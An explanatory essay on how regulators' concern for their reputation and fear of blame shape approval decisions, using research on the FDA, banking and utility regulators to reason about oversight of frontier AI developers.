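# How regulators' concern for their own reputation shapes oversight of frontier AI developers

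## How a regulator's reputation shapes its decisions

A regulator is a public agency that sets and enforces rules for an industry, and most of what it does depends on other people's cooperation. Legislators set its budget and legal powers, companies supply most of its information, and scientists, journalists and judges review its decisions. Political scientists and economists have studied for several decades how this dependence affects officials, particularly how the wish to protect their reputation and avoid blame influences which products they allow onto the market.

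Britain, the United States and the European Union have all set up bodies to test or regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some proposals would go further and require companies to get official approval before releasing one. Whether officials under such a regime would err towards caution or leniency depends partly on which mistakes they would be blamed for.

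The kind of blame a regulator risks depends on the legal form of its oversight. Under approval regulation, a company must test its product and may release it only if the regulator agrees after seeing the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles new medicines this way, so it will have approved any new drug that later does harm. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials with rights to information and wide discretion over what to demand. Bank supervisors, the usual example, approve much less in advance. After a collapse, they are more often embarrassed by a memo showing that they knew of the problem and chose not to act on it, which is known as forbearance. A testing body evaluates models but cannot itself forbid their release, so people can accuse it of missing a danger but cannot fairly accuse it of letting a dangerous model out. A company that gave it access voluntarily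 can also withdraw that access. Any of these bodies may also use delegation, letting a company's own staff or a private firm carry out checks on its behalf, which saves work and puts somebody else's name on the result.

### Reputation and its audiences

The standard definition of organisational reputation comes from *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's study of the FDA. It defines reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's "unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations", held across networks of audiences (quoted in *Taking Stock*, Moshe Maor's review of research on how regulators communicate). An audience is any group whose opinion the agency depends on, such as legislators, ministers, regulated companies, scientists, the press or the public. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) adds beliefs about the agency's intentions and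 history. Audiences form these beliefs at a distance, and the resulting reputation can be much better or worse than the agency deserves.

Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four parts. Performance is whether the agency does its job, and does it vigorously enough that companies take it seriously. Morality is whether it protects the people it is meant to protect and shows some compassion to those its decisions hurt. Procedure is whether it follows the proper rules when making decisions, and technical skill is whether its staff and methods are good. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) argues that an agency will rarely do well on all four, because several audiences watch it at once and care about different parts.

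Her example is the European dispute over glyphosate, a common weedkiller. In 2017 critics attacked the European Food Safety Authority's assessment of the chemical. The agency's director replied that the claims looked like part of "an orchestrated campaign" against a scientific process laid down in law, and later wrote that representing the public's values was a job for politicians. That was a strong answer for scientists and lawyers, but for people who wanted to know whether the agency was on their side, it came close to a refusal to discuss the matter. The European Chemicals Agency, caught up in the same dispute, concentrated on openness instead. Its staff published questions and answers, dealt with what one official called enormous numbers of press queries, and held a long session so that everyone could be heard, none of which they normally did in routine cases.

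Carpenter's advice for explaining what a regulator does is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". But with half a dozen audiences, almost any decision will please at least one, so identifying a pleased audience afterwards explains very little. Rimkutė concedes that researchers still know little about which demands agencies put first when demands conflict. Researchers can avoid after-the-fact explanations by stating in advance which audience could hurt the agency and how, then checking whether the agency's decisions change as that threat grows or fades.

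### Avoiding blame

Concern for reputation can make a regulator ambitious as well as defensive. The case for expecting defensiveness starts with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which is about politicians. Weaver argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, a tendency he calls negativity bias. Politicians therefore have more to lose from an unpopular act than to gain from a popular one, so they will keep awkward questions off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else or join whichever side is winning.

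Unelected officials answer to elected politicians. Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that politicians given data on a public service became more willing to hold its managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. If that holds generally, officials will hear mostly about their mistakes, even if they make few.

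Blame avoidance means choosing actions, rules or words to escape responsibility for a bad outcome, even if doing so harms the public somewhat. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts the methods into three strategies. Presentational strategies try to change how people see an event. The main ones are winning the argument, declaring the matter closed, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. Agency strategies change who holds formal responsibility, mainly through delegation. Policy strategies change the work itself. For instance, officials adopt a strict protocol so that they can show they followed it, whatever happens.

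A model approval regime may require a test because it detects danger or because leaving it out would look bad, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Boerbaitz's review of Hood's *The Blame Game* makes this the main objection to Hood's method, since a researcher must either know what officials were thinking or infer it from the consequences. A minister who hands a decision to an expert panel, for example, may want better decisions, protection from blame, or both. Hood answers that the motive does not always matter, because a reorganisation undertaken in self-defence can still improve the service. That seems right for judging a particular reform, but predicting what officials will do next requires some idea of what they are afraid of.

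Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance from the reactive kind, which begins after accusations have started. Reactive manoeuvres leave records such as press releases and testimony. There is less evidence of anticipatory ones because they mostly consist of not acting, such as not approving a product or not closing a bank.

### When regulators answer back

The best-documented effect of reputation is on how agencies respond to criticism. In *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013) coded how Israel's banking regulator responded to public comment between 1998 and mid-2009. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was strong, which suggested confidence, and on matters outside its jurisdiction, which suggested a wish to avoid being associated with other bodies' problems. It responded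 on core parts of its job where its reputation was weaker or still forming.

A second study of Israel's banking regulator, *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication* (Gilad, Maor and Bloom, 2015), compared the content of its replies to two kinds of accusation between 1996 and 2012. When critics called the regulator too lenient, it was more inclined to admit that there was a problem, though it mostly blamed someone else. When they called it too strict, it tended to deny the charge. This is what we would expect if officials thought a reputation for leniency was more dangerous than one for strictness, though the evidence covers only banking in Israel.

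The Israeli evidence covers only one regulator, but a study of the US Federal Reserve by Manuela Moschella and Luca Pinto, summarised by Maor, offers some support. When the Fed was more worried about having to reverse its policies, it gave more attention to credit easing and systemic financial regulation, where its reputation was weak or new. Individual case studies have also documented central banks falling silent when public controversy reaches their core business, and Braun and Düsterhöft's *Noisy Politics, Quiet Technocrats* sets out to test the theory that they do this. The Israeli regulator, by contrast, spoke up on parts of its core business. An agency's silence therefore cannot by itself show whether its officials feel secure or threatened.

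### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that decides whether a product may be sold can make two mistakes. It can allow a product that turns out to do serious harm (wrongful approval), or hold back one whose benefits outweighed its harms (wrongful delay). Both can hurt people badly, but the victims of wrongful approval are usually much easier to see. They used a particular product, and a dated document shows that an official agreed to its sale. Most of the people a delayed product would have helped never learn that it could have helped them, so newspapers rarely have individual victims to report on.

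A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the public loses 100 units if a harmful AI model is released and 10 if a good one is held back, and let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful. The expected loss is 100*p* from approving the model and 10(1 − *p*) from refusing it. Approval is better when 100*p* is less than 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below 10/110, or about 9%.

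If outsiders notice only a fifth of the cost of delay, an official who cares solely about blame counts a loss of 2 where the public loses 10. The threshold for withholding a model then drops to 2/102, or about 2%. The official would therefore withhold a model with a 5% chance of being harmful, even though releasing it would serve the public interest.

Concern for reputation can just as easily make a regulator too lenient. Suppose companies publicize the full cost of delay, but investigators can trace only a tenth of any harm back to the regulator. The official then weighs a visible harm of 10 against a delay cost of 10, and approves any model with less than an even chance of causing harm. Approving a model with a 30% chance of harm has an expected cost to the public of 30, while refusing it has an expected cost of 7. The threshold depends only on how visible the two costs are relative to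 each other. If outsiders overlooked half of each, it would stay at 9%.

The common belief that regulators are too cautious by nature therefore depends on both the theory and the fact that people harmed by drugs can usually be identified. It is unclear whether the same is true of AI. Some harms from a model would be sudden and traceable, but others, such as a gradual rise in fraud, might never be traced to a particular release decision. Meanwhile, a developer whose product is stuck in review knows what the delay is costing and can publicize it.

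The example is simplified. Officials seldom know *p*, and they can often learn more about it by waiting. Carpenter's mathematical model of drug approval starts from this point, and formal models of bank regulators who delay closing a failing bank contain a similar idea. A legislature may also have openly chosen more caution than a simple sum of costs would imply. A low threshold is therefore evidence of blame avoidance only if it moves with publicity while the costs stay the same.

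### Rival explanations

Several older theories could explain lenient or slow regulation without mentioning reputation. The best known is regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler put forward in 1971. It holds that the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the crude version, this is because officials sell their decisions for money or future jobs. Capture and reputation theories make the same prediction whenever the industry is the regulator's most vocal audience. Their predictions differ when a scandal makes the public more vocal. Officials protecting their reputation should then get tougher on the industry, while captured officials should keep favouring it as far as they dare.

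An agency that guards its reputation would try to avoid a new duty that seemed likely to end in disgrace, even if the duty came with funding. By contrast, William Niskanen's theory holds that bureaucrats seek bigger budgets or an easier life, and an agency run by such bureaucrats would welcome any new duty that came with funding.

Political control is harder to separate from reputation, since ministers and legislators are themselves an audience. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Rachel Potter notes that the president, Congress and the courts can all upend a US agency's work, and argues that agencies speed up or slow down their rulemaking with that in mind. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when obeying politicians would damage an agency's standing with its professional peers. George Krause and Kevin Corder studied such a case, the economic forecasts of US executive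 agencies. According to Rimkutė's account of their results, stable agencies with a reputation for competence tended to resist political pressure, while less stable ones were more likely to slant their forecasts to suit politicians. Each theory therefore fit a different group of agencies. The bodies that oversee AI are all new, and new bodies look more like the less stable group.

A simple shortage of staff also belongs on the list. It would make an agency as slow or superficial in obscure matters as in prominent ones, and hiring should fix it.

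### Minimal squawk

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver tries to separate the effects of reputation from those of capture. She takes the phrase "minimal squawk" from George Hilton, who used it in 1972 to describe regulators who choose whatever produces the least complaint. The officials she describes want to do a good job and are not corrupt or lazy, but they also want to look good to an evaluator, who might be a future employer or their professional peers. She quotes a British health service manager who, after nearly twenty years, had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

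In her model, a regulator must be either tough or generous with a firm. The right decision is to be tough if the firm's costs are low and generous if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them, which is more accurate if the regulator is more able. Each regulator knows her own ability, but the evaluator does not. The firm announces in advance that it will complain if the regulator is wrongly tough and keep quiet if she is wrongly generous.

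In a hypothetical example, an able regulator is right 90% of the time and a less able one 60%, and the evaluator initially thinks the two equally likely. If both types follow their evidence, a tough decision that proves correct raises the evaluator's estimate that the regulator is able from 50% to 60%, and one that proves wrong cuts it to 20%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%, because nobody finds out whether it was right. After a tough decision, the estimate averages 56% for an able regulator and 44% for a less able one. The less able regulator therefore has a reason to be generous even when her evidence supports a tough decision.

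A less able regulator cannot be generous to the firm every time. If less able regulators were always generous, any tough decision would signal ability, and they would all want to make one. Leaver shows that when reputation matters enough, they are generous in some cases and tough in others, and that they are generous more often as reputation matters more. The bias favours the firm only because the firm is the one that complains. If generous decisions were the ones exposed to scrutiny, less able regulators would be too tough instead, and if the quality of every decision became known, there would be no bias.

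Leaver tested this on the US state commissions that set electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, the commission should open a formal review and lower prices. Doing nothing is generous to the company and few people will notice it, while a tough review makes the company's figures public in a hearing, where anyone can check them. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and Leaver's theory predicts fewer reviews when terms are short, because commissioners then care more about their next job. She takes regulatory capture to predict the opposite, on the view that long terms give firms and officials time to build the trust that corruption needs.

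Her data cover 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed the length of the term, which fell on average from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies under review in those states dropped from about 64% to 5%, compared with a drop from 57% to 24% in states that kept long terms throughout. That comparison covers few states and is significant only at the 10% level. In regressions that control for the companies' finances and other features of the commissions, going from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 where costs had fallen most. An extra year of term was associated with household bills roughly $20 a year lower.

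Inexperience could produce the same pattern, since commissioners on short terms have less time to learn the job. Leaver replies that when states shortened terms, the number of reviews fell at once, although the sitting commissioners had lost none of their experience. This reply is fair but not conclusive, and she says that following individual commissioners over time would be a better test. Her records also do not consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review. The lower bills suggest that commissions did, because reviews requested by companies would tend to raise prices.

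The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, a critique from an American think tank, accepts the pattern Leaver found but argues that it can still be capture. On this view, Leaver rejects only capture by bribery, whereas capture usually works through legal influence. Large companies have the most lawyers and the most access to the press, so they can complain the loudest, and sometimes the regulated firm is itself the future employer whose opinion counts. Leaver did not examine whether commissioners on short terms were especially lenient towards the biggest utilities, which would be a fuller test. The objection is a good one, because it means that fear of complaint may be one way capture happens, and that leniency towards a powerful company is weak evidence for either the reputation theory or the capture theory alone. It does not, however, support the bribery explanation.

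### When a good name weakens oversight

The discussion so far has concerned agencies that worry about losing esteem. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) examines what happens to the elected politicians who are supposed to be in charge when an agency has plenty of it. Bertelli and Busuioc do not deny that reputation can produce better policy, and Carpenter's work gives examples.

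Legislators have limited time and mostly inspect an agency when somebody complains, a habit that political scientists call fire-alarm oversight. Few people complain about an agency they admire. If legislators do find fault, punishing a popular agency may anger its supporters, so legislators have little to gain from looking. The same supporters make it politically risky to write strict procedures into the law when the agency takes on a new task. A good reputation therefore weakens legislators' control both before and after the agency acts, and the effect is strongest for the most powerful agencies.

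This would do little harm if reputation tracked competence and an agency's admirers resembled the public. Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation would then be a useful guide to where inspection is not needed, but they doubt that these conditions are often met. Admirers can be numerous and varied and still be unrepresentative. This is a particular worry in a technical field like AI, where many of the people able to judge a safety test work for the companies whose models are being tested.

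Nor is it safe to assume competence. Bertelli and Busuioc cite Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA's public advisory committees, panels of outside experts that the agency may consult before approving a drug. The riskiest drugs go to these committees, and they more often run into safety problems later. Yet the FDA is less likely to face a congressional hearing over its failures when it has consulted its advisers in public, perhaps because legislators are satisfied that it aired the risks openly.

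Their other example is the Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Ministers, bankers and foreign regulators admired its reliance on broad principles rather than detailed rules, and other countries copied it. But it badly underestimated the risks the banks were running and failed to notice that the mortgage lender Northern Rock could easily run out of money. None of its admirers discovered these failures until the crisis, and the government later abolished it.

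## The FDA after thalidomide: why drug reviewers learned to wait

### Frances Kelsey and the 1962 amendments

Much of the FDA's reputation as a protector comes from not approving thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The file went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the safety data were poor and kept telling Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking for more information in November 1961, when German doctors connected the drug with severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

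Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. When the American press took up the story in 1962, Kelsey became a national hero, and President Kennedy gave her the President's Award for Distinguished Federal Civilian Service. That October Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended automatic clearance, which had let a drug onto the market if officials did nothing. Officials now had to approve each drug, so they could expect a share of the blame if it did harm.

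The popular story is slightly oversimplified. As the Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank critical of the FDA, points out, the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm came to light and might well have approved it. Kelsey had insisted on better evidence, which looked like foresight once the harm was known. The new requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a different problem, since thalidomide did work as a sedative.

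Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats the resulting reputation as an asset, whether or not the agency deserved it. It brought the FDA public support and wider discretion, gave it some protection from political attack, and helped it recruit and keep good staff. According to a commentary quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic of the FDA, in *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, the honours taught Kelsey's colleagues that officials get no credit for lives saved by acting quickly. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the incentives rather than from evidence of what reviewers thought.

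### A model of waiting

Carpenter's 2004 paper turns the concern for reputation into a mathematical model. A company submits a drug, and the agency must decide when to approve it. For simplicity, the agency knows how well the drug works but not how many people it will harm in a given period, a number Carpenter calls its danger, µ. Trials provide evidence about µ, but the evidence is noisy. The total harm observed by time *t* is

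X(*t*) = µ*t* + σz(*t*)

where z(*t*) is random noise and σ sets how large it is.

The agency begins with an estimate of how dangerous new drugs are, with mean *m* and variance *s*. As trial results come in, it revises this estimate by Bayes' rule. The new estimate is an average of *m*, weighted by 1/*s*, and the rate of harm seen in the trials, weighted by *t*/σ², so longer trials count for more. As the trials continue, the agency's remaining uncertainty, S(*t*) = 1/(1/*s* + *t*/σ²), shrinks towards zero.

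Approval gives the agency a political payoff, A, which is larger when more people are demanding the drug. It also costs the agency µ in reputation in every later period. If it discounts the future at a rate δ, the net gain from approval is A − µ/δ, which is positive whenever µ is below δA. An agency that knew µ would therefore approve any drug with a danger below δA. One that has to estimate µ holds out for a lower figure, because the next batch of results might change its mind. It approves once the estimate falls to a barrier

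η(*t*) = δA − (S(*t*)²/2σ²) × F″

where F″ is the curvature of the value of an open review, that is, how sharply that value bends as the estimated danger changes. The whole second term is the value of waiting. It is large while the agency is unsure and disappears as evidence accumulates, so the barrier rises towards δA.

Suppose new drugs harm 10 people a month on average, one drug under review harms 6 a month in trials, and four months of trials deserve as much weight as the agency's prior knowledge. After four months, the agency estimates that the drug harms 8 people a month. If δA is 8.5, a cost-benefit comparison already favours approval, but the agency waits if the barrier is still at 7.5. After eight months, the trials count for twice as much as the prior, so the estimate falls to about 7.3. If the barrier has risen to 7.8 by then, the agency approves the drug.

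Officials in this model delay even though they are neutral about risk, because Carpenter assumes that the agency cannot undo an approval. In practice the FDA can get a drug withdrawn, but he assumes that this does not repair its reputation, because everyone learns from the recall that the agency made a mistake.

Recalls are worth a lot to patients because they stop a drug from hurting anyone else. An agency that gets no benefit from recalls will, other things being equal, wait longer before approving a drug than patients would want. But even a regulator with no concern for its reputation would wait for a time if recalls were slow or costly. The model explains why drug reviewers wait, but delay alone does not show that they wait too long.

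In the model, the agency cannot reject a drug, but some drugs never reach the barrier for approval and stay under review indefinitely. This resembles the FDA's actual practice of calling a drug "not approvable", after which the company can return with more data.

### Prominent diseases and early entrants

A larger payoff raises the barrier, so the agency approves sooner. In a simplified case from one of Carpenter's proofs, the expected wait is proportional to 1/(δA − µ). For a drug with a danger (µ) of 6, raising δA from 8 to 10 would halve the expected wait.

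The agency's benefit from approving a drug depends on how many people have the disease, how many of them the drug would cure, and how many citizens will press the agency on behalf of each patient. A disease with a well-organised lobby or a lot of press coverage therefore gets faster reviews, even if companies have no influence over the agency.

The same reasoning implies that the first drug for a disease tends to be approved faster than later ones. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying the regulator once they have a treatment that works for them. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them, approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug that cured 80% of the remaining 40,000 would satisfy only 32,000, so it would wait longer for approval even though it is better. The order can reverse when the first drug is weak. If the first drug cured only 10% of patients,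 it would satisfy 10,000 people, while a second that cured 12% of the rest would satisfy 10,800.

AIDS activists behaved much as the model assumes. They besieged the FDA while it was reviewing the drug ddI. To protest the price of AZT, which the agency had already approved, they instead chained themselves up at the New York Stock Exchange. The manufacturer then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

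Companies that submit many drugs also do better in the model, because the agency is less uncertain about them. This holds, up to a point, even for a company with a slightly worse safety record than average. Large companies submit more drugs and often reach new markets first, so they get faster approvals even though they have not captured the regulator. Stigler advised working out a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, and Carpenter's model shows how that can go wrong.

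### Testing the model

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested these ideas on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. About 41% of these drugs had not been approved, and academic studies had usually left such drugs out. For the rest, approval took just under 25 months on average, compared with about seven at the end of the 1950s.

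Drugs for diseases with more press coverage were reviewed much faster. An extra 289 *Washington Post* stories about a disease (one standard deviation), mostly from the years before the company submitted its drug, were associated with a review 8.7 months shorter. This estimate controls for how common and deadly the disease was, neither of which had a detectable effect of its own, and for the strength of its patient groups. The result comes close to the earlier test for blame avoidance, which is whether decisions change with publicity alone.

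The average disease had only about 70 such stories in 1995, though, so the comparison is largely between a few famous diseases and all the others. Missing data on diseases also cut the sample by about a third. Newspapers may write more about diseases for which doctors badly need new drugs, a need that death rates would not fully capture.

The evidence on early entrants was mixed at first. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but the difference vanished when Carpenter and colleagues controlled for broad categories of disease. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and five others, 2010) examined 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue added 3.6 months to its expected review. Disease characteristics accounted for much of this pattern and company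 characteristics did not, which favours patient pressure over capture as the explanation. The effect also appeared stronger after the 1962 amendments. However, the study covered only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, a restriction criticised in the 2004 paper.

The 2004 results gave capture theory little support. Lobbying spending had no consistent effect after controlling for how many drugs a company had previously submitted, though this test was fairly weak because it applied figures from 1997 and 1998 to the whole period. Foreign companies, which cannot contribute directly to American election campaigns, got their approvals about two months sooner than domestic ones. Familiarity did matter, with about six more previous submissions associated with a review three months shorter.

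Reviewers also seem to trust well-regarded companies more when the agency is under threat. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, found that companies with high scientific standing got faster approvals, and that their advantage grew after a major drug withdrawal in the industry. Standing in unrelated fields helped more than standing in the drug's own field. Reviewers may therefore have valued a respected name partly because it made an approval easier to defend, and not only as evidence about the drug.

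Staffing explains part of the delay too. In a study of 843 applications, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. Concern for reputation may determine which drugs the agency reviews first, but the length of the queue also depends on the number of staff.

A long wait doesn't guarantee a safe drug either. In Carpenter's model the barrier rises over time, so the agency may accept a higher estimated danger late in a review than early on. The economist McClellan, using a different model and data on FDA decisions, found that longer clinical trials were associated with more wrongful approvals.

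### The drugs that disappeared

None of these tests shows whether the FDA was too cautious overall. The best-known attempt to find out is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. An average of 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

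Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have been introduced without the amendments by projecting forward the pre-1962 relationship between new drugs and market size. The projection gave about 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a summary of research by critics of the agency. By that estimate, the United States was losing 25 new drugs a year.

He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money that patients saved by not buying useless ones. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, gives his result as a net loss of $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death. He also found that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of drugs that did not work.

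That last finding is the weak point, because Peltzman judged whether drugs worked largely from what doctors and patients bought, assuming they would abandon a useless drug once they had some experience with it. But many illnesses get better by themselves or vary from week to week, so a patient's experience can be a poor guide, which is why Congress had required controlled trials.

The FDA's later review of older drugs suggests that many ineffective ones had reached the market. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products dating from 1938 to 1962 to be ineffective. If the same share applied to new chemical entities, about 29 of the 42 introduced each year before the amendments would have worked. That is still 13 more than the yearly total for the later period, even if every later drug worked. On this rough reckoning, the objection removes about half of the loss Peltzman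 found.

Comparisons with Europe help show how much of the remainder American regulation caused. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the new drugs that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Both countries got 82, while 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. People came to call this gap the "drug lag".

But drug development was also slowing in Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the 1962 amendments must have contributed, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries. Britain is an imperfect comparison, though, because it also tightened its controls after thalidomide.

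More drugs also meant more accidents. Critics of the FDA wanted Americans to have British drugs such as practolol, a treatment for heart disease. Practolol turned out to cause serious eye damage in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Even a firm estimate of the loss would not show how much of it came from officials guarding their reputation. Congress had ordered companies to run more trials, and by 1976 developing a drug cost about $24 million, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Companies would have dropped some projects because of the expense even if the FDA's reviewers had been bold. Peltzman's figures measure the effect of the whole regulatory regime. Carpenter's tests are better evidence about officials' motives because they compare drugs that faced much the same law but different amounts of publicity.

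Another reply to Peltzman is that strict approval may have created much of the value of the drugs that passed. In a history of American food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law notes that markets may work badly when buyers cannot judge quality. Doctors who cannot tell good drugs from bad ones will be wary of both, so a regulator they trust can increase demand for all the drugs it approves. The amendments also made companies run controlled trials, which few had done before, and doctors still rely on this kind of evidence when choosing treatments. Peltzman's calculation gives little weight to either benefit. Both are hard to value, but leaving them out overstates the law's net cost.

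### One standard for every disease

Another way to check whether the FDA is too cautious is to ask which statistical standard would do the least harm. In a typical trial, companies must show a result that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing. Lowering that limit keeps out more useless drugs but, for a trial of a given size, also rejects more good ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the least harmful limit for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

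They first put the two mistakes on a common scale, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. They set the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07, the average for harm from medical treatment. Missing a drug that works does as much harm as the disease itself, which they estimated from deaths and years of disability. For pancreatic cancer this is 0.71, so rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer it is 0.05, so rejecting a good drug is the smaller mistake.

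The calculation also counts the harm done during the trial to volunteers who take a useless drug and to patients waiting for a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs entering such trials work, and chose the trial size and pass mark that minimised total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
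| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% threshold for false positives was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the optimal threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

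The working paper's results only partly support the view that the FDA is far too conservative. FEE, an American free-market foundation, took the paper as support for that view in its commentary *A Deadly Caution* (2015), but the FDA appears too lax for diabetes and breast cancer. If the agency feared only wrongful approval, it should be too strict for every disease.

A fixed convention seems a better explanation. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the customary figures came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Concern for reputation may still help keep the convention in place, since an official who applied the usual standard is easier to defend than one who chose a looser standard for a particular drug.

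The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 40% worked, the same formula would give roughly 17%.

The share of drugs that work would probably change if the standard changed. Carpenter's 2004 paper explains that if a regulator relaxed its reviews because companies were submitting only good drugs, companies would start to submit bad ones. A limit of 28% would lead companies to test many drugs that are not worth testing today, so the best limit is probably lower than the calculation suggests, though it would have to be much lower to justify 2.5% for pancreatic cancer.

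In practice, the FDA can accept a greater risk that a drug will not work when patients are very ill and have few alternatives, as the UCLA Anderson Review explains, although this flexibility is hard to justify to the public and can look unfair. The agency still favors the conventional limit, however. In January 2026 it published guidance on Bayesian trials, which can take earlier evidence into account. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design method the agency proposes is to calibrate the trial to the rate at which useless drugs would pass.

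## The FDA under pressure to approve faster

### AIDS and the visible victims of delay

AIDS patients, unlike most people who miss out on a delayed drug, knew about the drugs they were waiting for. By 1988 the disease had killed tens of thousands of Americans, many of them young men in the same few cities, and patients there followed the progress of experimental drugs closely. On 11 October that year more than a thousand protesters, led by the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some carried cardboard tombstones that blamed the agency for deaths from AIDS, and police arrested about 175 people.

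The FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. Later in October 1988, the FDA issued rules that allowed drugs for life-threatening diseases to be approved after fewer stages of testing. The protest was at most part of the reason, since a White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer.

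A bigger change came in 1992 with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or scan that officials think is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. In Carpenter's model of waiting, the agency is collecting part of its evidence after approval, which makes sense only if it is willing to withdraw a drug that fails those trials.

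For HIV drugs, the usual surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. It was an imperfect guide to survival. In the Concorde trial, published in the early 1990s, giving AZT to people before they had symptoms raised their CD4 counts without clearly helping them live longer. But faster approval also saved many lives. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination treatment work, in 42 days in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1998.

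Activists disagreed about how far the FDA should go in speeding up approvals. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, asked the FDA to demand a larger trial before approving an early drug of the same type as indinavir. Another AIDS advocate later said of the faster approvals, "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs were reaching patients without good evidence that they worked.

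The fast routes have since spread well beyond AIDS drugs. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 had used at least one special designation or expedited route. More than one in ten of those approved since 1992 had received accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint.

### Fees and deadlines

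Congress addressed the general backlog with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies began paying fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to finish 90% of reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for all others, reduced to 10 after 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of that improvement must have come from the extra staff.

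Companies owe the application fee whatever the FDA decides, which eases the concern that industry funding leads to capture. The deadline puts more direct pressure on reviewers. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that if the agency missed too many deadlines, it stood to lose tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. A late review is obvious and quickly penalized, while the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain, may take years to appear, and may never be traced to the haste. An official protecting the agency's reputation could therefore reasonably worry more about missing the deadline than about approving too quickly.

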